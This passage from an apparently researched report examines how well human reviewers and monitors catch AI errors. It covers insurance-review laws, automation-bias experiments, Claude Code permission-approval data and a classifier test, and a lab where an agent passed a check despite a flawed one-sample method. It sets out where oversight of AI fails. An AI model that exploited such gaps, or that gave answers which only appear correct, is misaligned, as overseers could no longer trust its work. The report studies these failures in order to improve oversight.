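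Under the ruling, the score's influence on the result matters more than who signed it, but that influence can be hard to prove. A bank employee who reads every applicant's accounts and then agrees with the score 99 times in 100 has the same record as one who agrees as often without reading them. Article 22 also doesn't require a decision to be correct, and a person can take a real part in a decision and still get it wrong.

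### Arizona's rule on insurance refusals

Arizona has a much narrower law, which took effect after 30 June 2026. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), a health insurer's medical director must individually review any refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

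The Arizona Medical Association says in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) that the state's law stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is one of its effects, but the law never mentions AI. The words "any other source" cover a nurse or an outside contractor as well as a program. An earlier version of the bill did bar AI from refusing claims, and it made a refusal without individual review an act of unprofessional conduct. Neither provision is in the final law, so software may still recommend a refusal as long as the medical director reviews it.

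The rule is easier to follow than Article 14 because it specifies which person must review a decision and when. Like Medicare's WISeR trial, it requires the review at the point where a mistake would deny someone treatment. But it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the director to open the patient's records. A director who glances at a summary and agrees would probably claim to have used independent judgement, and a patient would find it hard to show otherwise.

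### How often people follow wrong advice

All three laws depend on reviewers noticing errors. Automation bias can make them follow wrong advice even when other information contradicts it, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Experiments on AI advice mostly measure the first of these.

A person who agrees with a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone doesn't show that the AI caused the mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, therefore counts the cases in which someone makes a correct judgement and then abandons it after seeing wrong AI output. This measure would include a pharmacist who had worked out that the clinic's boxes held 100 tablets, then changed the figure to ten after seeing the system's answer.

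*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they said came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
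|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an employer couldn't have told from those cases which group would catch a mistake. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. However, the product was imaginary, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

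Wrong advice from an AI can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated test of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without it. According to the review, explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

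People also correct fewer of an AI's errors when a correction takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 people labelling data, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many review screens let reviewers accept a recommendation with one click but require them to fill in a form to reject it.

Other studies found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks like those in their jobs, while many of the nine used online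 workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from people with no reason to try. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were doing a task from their profession.

Counting only the errors that reviewers catch can overstate their benefit, because reviewers also introduce errors when they overturn correct recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who overturns half of the wrong ones removes 25 errors, but overturning 5% of the 950 correct ones adds about 48. The final decisions then contain about 73 errors, compared with 50 if no one had reviewed them.

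### Approving a coding agent's commands

People who use coding agents routinely review AI decisions, and the companies that make the agents can see how they do it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve more of its actions automatically but also interrupt it more often. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%, where a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work.

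Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, since people who approve each action in advance have little need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions people miss, since most turns may need no intervention. Only 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply missing context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

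Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of how often people miss dangerous commands. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them a coding task in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

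An automated check, a separate AI classifier that examines each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Adding these reviewers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught by only about half a percentage point.

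Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it would stop asking for approvals by default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working on someone else's code, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. Even so, people behave similarly on their own projects. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. The high approval rate is partly justified because most requests are harmless, but people who approve so many also get used to clicking without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

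Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole job. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste. But a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes something the user understands, whereas a single command may mean little by itself. This supports Huang's argument that people think about an agent's work as a task and not as a series of commands. It also suggests that users pay more attention to one well-placed question than to many small ones.

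Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its own test supports this for routine commands, but the company still recommends that users themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What a biology laboratory shows about oversight

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) explain why review is hard even for people who want to do it well. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only once they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and have some control over it. In the products they observed, builders tended to provide a pause button or an approval request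 and to neglect the first two conditions.

The laboratory's work involved all three practices that the report describes. The first is auditing after the agent has finished. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Its answer passed because it was within the permitted range. When the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

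Such audits take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, the system behind many of the failed runs in the Villanova study, in which the agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. Few people would spend that long checking an answer they could look up themselves.

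Live monitoring can catch a mistake before the work is finished, but the reviewer has to keep up with the agent. The lead researcher, Ryo, used a simple graph of the fly's left and right front legs that he could check at a glance. When a fly walks, the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. But the graph could not reveal every error. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the graph still looks right.

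Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts, for example by restricting which folders it can open or how much it can spend. A narrower access token at PocketOS would have been one such limit. Guidance is harder to get right. The agent had to guess at the method if the biologists gave it too few instructions, but writing out every step meant that they did much of the scientific work themselves.

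Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain what each setting does, and show each user only the information they need. Before they adopt a system, organisations that use agents should secure access to the records and the right to an independent review. They should also give overseers time, training and the authority to halt the work, and not leave oversight to individual users.

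These recommendations are based on close observation of a few tasks, and the report doesn't measure how many errors each practice catches, so it is better evidence of how mistakes get past capable reviewers than of how often they do. The testers' falling catch rate fits the report's warning that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent.

### Four hundred recommendations a day

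Workload limits how carefully a reviewer can check. A reviewer who has to check 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If finding and opening the original records takes five minutes, the reviewer can't look at them and has to judge each recommendation by whether it sounds reasonable. A wrong figure can sound reasonable, as the clinic's pack size did.

Suppose 20 of the 400 cases are wrong and the reviewer catches a fifth of those errors. Now suppose a program picks out the 40 riskiest cases and puts the relevant records next to each one. The reviewer has 12 minutes per case and, with those records, catches 80% of the errors among the 40. These rates are invented to illustrate that the benefit depends on how many of the errors are in the cases the program picks and what share of those the reviewer catches.

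| | All 400 cases | 40 riskiest cases | 40 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 72 seconds | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 4 | 11 | 1 or 2 |
| Errors that get through | 16 | 9 | 18 or 19 |

Selecting cases nearly triples the number of errors caught without adding staff, but only if the selection is good. The reviewer catches more this way than by skimming all 400 cases only if the 40 selected include more than five of the 20 errors. An AI system that selects cases by its own confidence may leave out the errors it is most sure about. It is safer to select them by signs from outside the system, such as a missing document, two records that disagree, or a large amount of money at stake.

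The other 360 cases go through without human review, and in this example they contain six errors. The reviewer could also check four of them at random each day, which would cut the time per case to about 11 minutes. Over 20 working days, those 80 cases would contain one or two errors on average. These checks would find too few errors to protect the people affected, but over several months they would show whether the selection was missing many.

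This arrangement would also conflict with a law that required a person to review every decision. Arizona's rule avoids much of the problem by covering only refusals, but an insurer that refuses 400 requests a day would still have to give its medical director enough time to review them. Selecting cases for review also doesn't help much when the risky ones all arrive at once, as Waymo's remote staff found during the blackout.

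### Whether review prevents harm or moves the blame

Critics say that a nominal reviewer makes matters worse, because the organisation can point to a person who approved the decision. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The reviewer takes the blame and so protects the organisation and the system's builder, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The reviewer with 72 seconds per case fits this description. After a wrong decision, the organisation could discipline that reviewer, whose approval is on file, without changing the software or the workload. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

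An experiment for the European Commission supports the critics. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. It concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

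Yet people with time, evidence and authority have stopped serious errors. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after they went back to the underlying intelligence. Until Robodebt, Australian staff could ask an employer for payslips before they raised a debt, and false debts spread when the government removed that step. In both examples, the reviewers looked at evidence that was not in the machine's output, and they had the power to stop the boarding or the debt. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse a command but had little reason to study it. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw no sign of which system was biased.

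These successes are individual cases, so they can't show how often good reviewers fail. Still, the two sides disagree less than it seems. The critics' evidence comes mainly from reviewers who saw little beyond a recommendation. Even Passi and Singh think human oversight will always be necessary, but they reject the idea that a person's presence is enough. Article 26 partly addresses this criticism by requiring training, authority and support, but an organisation could claim to provide all three and still assign a reviewer 400 cases a day.

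Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, proposed testing whether oversight works and not relying on it where it fails. An employer could test this as Anthropic does, by slipping known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and removing any that the reviewer approves before they take effect, so that no claimant loses money. If the reviewer catches only four out of 20, the employer knows that the workload or the evidence has to change.
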